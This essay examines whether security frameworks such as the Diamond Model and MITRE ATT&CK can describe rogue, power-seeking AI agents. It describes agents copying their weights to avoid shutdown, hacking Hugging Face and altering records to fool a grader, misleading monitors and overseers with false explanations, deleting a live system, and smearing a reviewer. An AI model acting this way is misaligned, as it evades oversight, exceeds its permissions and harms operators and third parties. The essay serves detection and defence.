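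Calculation and habit should lead to different behavior once the means stop being useful. An agent that calculates would stop, as the one that removed its script did, while one acting from habit would keep collecting access it had no plan for. METR describes plenty of such collecting too. The evidence of motive also comes largely from what the models wrote. Mythos 5's writing misled its readers at Anthropic, and when the company tested a new monitor on the transcript, the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

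## Can frameworks built for human intruders describe a power-seeking AI?

An AI agent's written account of its motives can mislead even the company that built it, and outsiders seldom see that account. They have to judge the agent by its actions, as security analysts have always judged human intruders. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published attempt to apply those analysts' methods to AI agents that have escaped human control. The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 unnamed people, including security engineers, AI safety researchers and investigators of human rights abuses. They regard the results of the twelve-week project as a starting point.

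They left out attacks in which people direct an AI to do harm. When the paper appeared on 23 June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of an AI system carrying out an attack on its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks later, so we can now compare some of the paper's predictions with a real case.

### The Diamond Model

The Diamond Model, which Caltagirone and colleagues published in 2013, describes an intrusion by four features: the adversary, the capability they use, the infrastructure they work from and the victim. An analyst who knows one feature can use it to look for the others. For example, if malware on a hospital's computer contacts a particular server, other organisations whose machines contact that server are probably victims too.

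Bollinger and colleagues chose this model partly because analysts already know it. The model also lets analysts record what they can observe and leave the rest blank, including what the adversary wants.

One profile of a power-seeking AI describes an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources in ways that cause serious harm. In the scenario, an agent inside a laboratory realises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. It obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. It then buys more computing power with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of software flaws.

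The table sets this profile beside what OpenAI's agents did:

| Feature | Profile of a power-seeking agent | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An advanced model, perhaps with copies, that tries to survive so that it can achieve its goal | About 700 agents trying to pass a test |
| Capability | Expert-level programming, which improves as the agent gains computing power | Skilled hacking, with the work divided among many agents |
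| Infrastructure | Cloud computers, access to models, money and stored copies of its weights | A shared software store, exposed credentials and some of Hugging Face's own machines |
| Victim | Its developer first, then cloud providers and the public, all of them incidental to its goal | OpenAI first, then Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find the grader or the answers |

The profile correctly identified the developer as the first victim, but it was less accurate about motive, because some of OpenAI's agents volunteered to ruin their own runs.

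Bollinger and colleagues note that an AI agent has no ideology or associates for an analyst to trace. It does have a lineage, meaning the laboratory that built it and the training it received, and they expect investigators to be able to trace this in the early stages. Hugging Face could not do so until OpenAI came forward. The lineage may be clear only to the developer.

Their other profile, institutional compromise, involves no escape. A defence ministry gives an AI system control over military supplies and judges it by its efficiency. The system starts rerouting supplies according to its own view of the threats, and gives its overseers explanations that satisfy them. The ministry discovers only in wartime that its forward positions are short of supplies. Nobody broke in, and there may never have been a single event to investigate.

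### Pairing warning signs with tactics

Bollinger and colleagues list eight kinds of behaviour that might show a loss of control. They attach an ATT&CK tactic to five of them:

| Behaviour | What it may be a sign of | ATT&CK tactic | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity without human pauses | Resource acquisition, or a wrongly learned goal | Persistence | Agents can imitate office hours |
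| Unusual requests to cloud or financial services | Resource acquisition, self-preservation | Resource Development | Most of the data are private |
| Coordination among copies of an agent, or instructions planted for other agents | Scheming, manipulation | Command and Control | Companies exaggerate what their agents do |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is really doing | Scheming, deception | Defense Evasion, plus a new tactic | People may see nothing wrong |
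| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Self-preservation, resource acquisition | Lateral Movement | Outsiders see little network traffic |

Resource acquisition and self-preservation appear together under both Resource Development and Lateral Movement, so an analyst cannot tell from either tactic which subgoal an agent is pursuing. The overlap is reasonable for an agent that copies itself, because each copy needs a computer to run on.

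Some of the pairings fit MITRE's definitions poorly. An agent that copies itself from its developer's servers to a rented one has left the target's environment, so Exfiltration and Resource Development describe this better than Lateral Movement. The Persistence pairing seems to confuse two meanings of the word. Its example is an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. MITRE uses the term for keeping a foothold in a system, which an intruder can do while inactive for months. Working without a break doesn't require a foothold.

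The paper also uses the Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE had replaced eight weeks earlier with Stealth and Defense Impairment. Giving overseers false explanations is closer to Stealth, because the agent leaves the oversight working and tries to look normal.

The paper gives no ATT&CK tactic for three behaviours: an online identity with no history, a gradual drift away from authorised decisions, and misconduct that users notice in their own conversations with an AI. The last has produced the most data. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming or similar behaviour, with 4.9 times as many per month at the end of the period as at the start. Bollinger and colleagues make this kind of collection a top priority, although they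 know of no security framework that directly applies to it.

### Which parts of the frameworks transfer

Bollinger and colleagues think analysts could sort an AI agent's actions by purpose in a matrix like ATT&CK's, but would need new techniques drawn from documented cases, because ATT&CK's existing techniques describe human attacks.

The verdict on techniques now seems too harsh, at least for agents that break into systems. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns about tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. It finds that they make intruders faster and let them attack more organisations, but do not change their tactics, techniques or procedures. People directed those attacks, but OpenAI's agents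 also used familiar methods, such as exposed credentials and a lasting administrator account. Anthropic did find that ATT&CK lacked an entry for a model that runs the attack itself.

An agent that doesn't have to break in is harder to describe with ATT&CK. The ministry's supply system would skip Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access, because the ministry gave it access. ATT&CK can also misdescribe accidents. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine task and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. An analyst could file the deletion under Impact, but that tactic is for intruders who want to do damage, and this agent was trying to make a repair.

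The kill chain transfers least, according to Bollinger and colleagues, because it works only if an attack follows a set order. One interviewee suggested that an AI's behaviour might be "scattered" instead. Some order will surely remain, since no agent can copy files from a machine it can't reach. But hundreds of agents can try different routes at once, so blocking one route may achieve little. An agent that already works inside the organisation also starts near the end of the chain, which leaves defenders no earlier phases to block.

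### The missing tactic

Bollinger and colleagues propose a new ATT&CK tactic, Capability Concealment, for an agent that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding the true scope of its actions. The name is a little misleading because it suggests that the agent hides its abilities rather than its actions, for instance by failing a test on purpose.

ATT&CK probably lacks such a tactic because intruders don't normally report to the organisations they break into. An AI agent reports to its operator all the time, and those reports may be most of what the operator knows about it. The closest documented case involves the OpenAI agents that set out to alter their own records, though mostly to fool an automated grader.

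Unlike the other tactics, the proposed one would specify whom the agent deceives. Suppose an agency's agent tells a foreign ministry's help desk that it is a new employee, then tells the agency that it has left the network when it hasn't. The lie to the help desk is part of the break-in, and the lie to the agency is Capability Concealment. Only someone who knows both what the agent reported and what it did could apply the label.

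Google DeepMind and independent authors have also extended ATT&CK to cover rogue AI.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Several interviewees doubted that frameworks for human attackers could be applied to AI without changes. One, an experienced open-source investigator, called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". Human groups have budgets, legal worries, bureaucracies and ideologies, from which analysts can infer a lot even about a group nobody has seen before. For example, decades of writing on Russian politics would help an analyst guess what a new Russian-backed group wants. Analysts would have no such background on a rogue AI agent, which the investigator compared to an alien invasion.

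Bollinger and colleagues accept this for an agent that has escaped, but not for one working inside an institution. Investigators of the ministry's supply system would know its stated objective, its access, the pressure on the ministry to deploy it quickly and the officials it answered to. They could study it much as they would an employee suspected of betraying the organisation.

The reply seems right, and the alien comparison may be too strong even for escaped agents. OpenAI's agents tried to cheat to pass a test, which is easy for a person to understand. An agency that sends an agent to spy also knows its orders, tools and training, while the ministry's technicians may find the agent as hard to interpret as the investigator feared.

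Bollinger and colleagues sort the remaining problems into three kinds. The conceptual problem is that an AI agent's goals may not be recognisable from its behaviour. Several interviewees mentioned an agent that was told to get its code accepted by a software project. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. The attempt served the goal in a sense, but few analysts would have predicted it from the task.

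In practice, defenders have to deal with the speed of AI agents and the difficulty of telling what kind of event has happened. Human campaigns usually take weeks or months and leave evidence along the way, but OpenAI's agents went from finding stray credentials to a mass attack in about a day. Analysts also have to ask more than who did it. They need to know whether the AI agent was misaligned, taken over by a person, or a normal system in unusual conditions, or whether the event was a publicity stunt. The last possibility matters because later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

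The most basic problem is that nobody fully understands how these systems reach decisions. Analysts may mistake harmless efficiency for malice, or miss real harm because it doesn't resemble anything a person would do. Bollinger and colleagues advise relying on observable behaviour and infrastructure, writing down assumptions and testing rival explanations. The problem has shrunk somewhat for developers because they can read an agent's reasoning, though that evidence is imperfect and outsiders usually can't see it.

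### Doing more than the task needs

Bollinger and colleagues asked three of their interviewees, a security professional and two researchers, which behaviour might separate an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing. All three doubted that timing would help much, because an agent could keep office hours. All three thought the best evidence was in what the agent produced, and they described three signs:

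- **Over-thoroughness.** A person disguising malicious code might obscure one function and rename a few variables. An AI might obscure the entire program.
- **A mismatch between skill and aim.** An attack at the level of a state intelligence service has a trivial target.
- **No trail of purchases.** Human intruders often buy passwords and tools on criminal markets, while an agent might do every step itself.

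The method behind these signs asks whether an action is proportionate to the task. Bollinger and colleagues express it with a formula that they adapt from research on testing AI systems:

p(v | π, θ)

P(v | π, θ) is the probability of a behaviour v, given the context π and the system's hidden properties θ, such as its actual goal. A defender sees v and part of π and wants to know θ. Copying a database to the company's backup server during working hours is normal, but sending it to an outside address at three in the morning isn't.

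The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme mismatch, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test for which they already had the answers. This partly supports the experts, none of whom had seen a rogue AI attack when they gave their opinions. However, the signs may show only that an AI did the work. A criminal who asks an AI tool to disguise some code may get a completely disguised program, even without asking for that. CISA says that tools under human direction try a wider variety of attack paths, and it advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity.

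One interviewee pointed out that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop the attack. As a result, nobody has the data to check how often either kind of attack shows these signs.

The ministry's technicians also can't tell whether thousands of copied emails are far more than the agent's orders required or exactly what they required, because they don't know the agent's task, which is part of π. The agency does know the task, but it would still get many false alarms if it flagged every agent that did far more than its task required. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents, 10 of which are defying orders, and that 60% of the defiant agents and 5% of the obedient ones do far more than they need to. The agency would flag 6 defiant agents and about 50 obedient ones, so only about one in nine flagged agents would be defiant. It would miss the other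 four defiant agents, perhaps because they only left something out of a report.

### What a tactic label leaves out

An ATT&CK label describes what an agent did, but not whom it did it for, so even a complete list of tactics cannot show whether an agent on an offensive mission is obeying or defecting. Bollinger and colleagues did not design their table for this case, since they excluded attacks that people direct.

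The label is often enough for the ministry's technicians, who can change the password and close the route without knowing who was in charge. Their government does need to know who was in charge before it decides whether to protest, retaliate or warn the agency that it has lost control of its agent.

A commander has the opposite problem, because most of what the agent does in the ministry's network is supposed to look like an attack. An alarm for Credential Access or Stealth would go off constantly. The commander could instead record, beside each tactic, which order covered the step and who holds what the agent gained. These facts would help with several of the five tests that separate a mission from a rogue action, provided the commander doesn't get both from the agent.

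### The US guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It was published by NIST (the US standards agency), the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA. The guidance begins with the agent's instructions, and it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

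The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, so obeying malicious text planted by an outsider does not count. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

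Applied to the spying mission, the two definitions give different answers:

| What the agent does | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the ministry's email, as ordered | Yes, at the ministry | No |
| Wipes the ministry's backups without orders | Yes, at the ministry | Yes |
| Spends the agency's money on something nobody approved | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Obeys a file planted by the ministry and sends it the agency's passwords | Yes, at the agency | No, because an adversary directed it |

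ATT&CK's labels leave out this distinction, but only someone who knows the agent's instructions can apply it. The ministry's technicians therefore could not use their logs to tell the first two rows apart.

The agencies do not base their definition of a control incident on ATT&CK. The guidance's introduction names two NIST publications, the Cybersecurity Framework and a guide to handling incidents, as examples of what the practices draw on, and it ties individual practices to entries in the Cybersecurity Framework. This makes sense for a document about prevention and response, since ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do.

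Some of the vocabulary is still familiar. Developers should map and restrict "potential persistence mechanisms", especially ways of copying a model's weights or running it unmonitored. Persistence here includes the agent's own survival as well as its access to a network. To address problems like those of the summer, developers should also limit communication between agents to intended channels, state the bounds of each task, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

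Detection may be the harder part. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked their systems down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

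An agency that sends an agent into a foreign network could not follow all of this advice. Persistence in the ministry's systems may be the point of the mission, and a strict list of permitted addresses would be hard to write for a network nobody has mapped. The agency could still forbid the agent to establish footholds elsewhere, copy its weights or contact other agents. But it would have to check these limits from its own side, because the agent would be under orders to hide its activity in the ministry's network.
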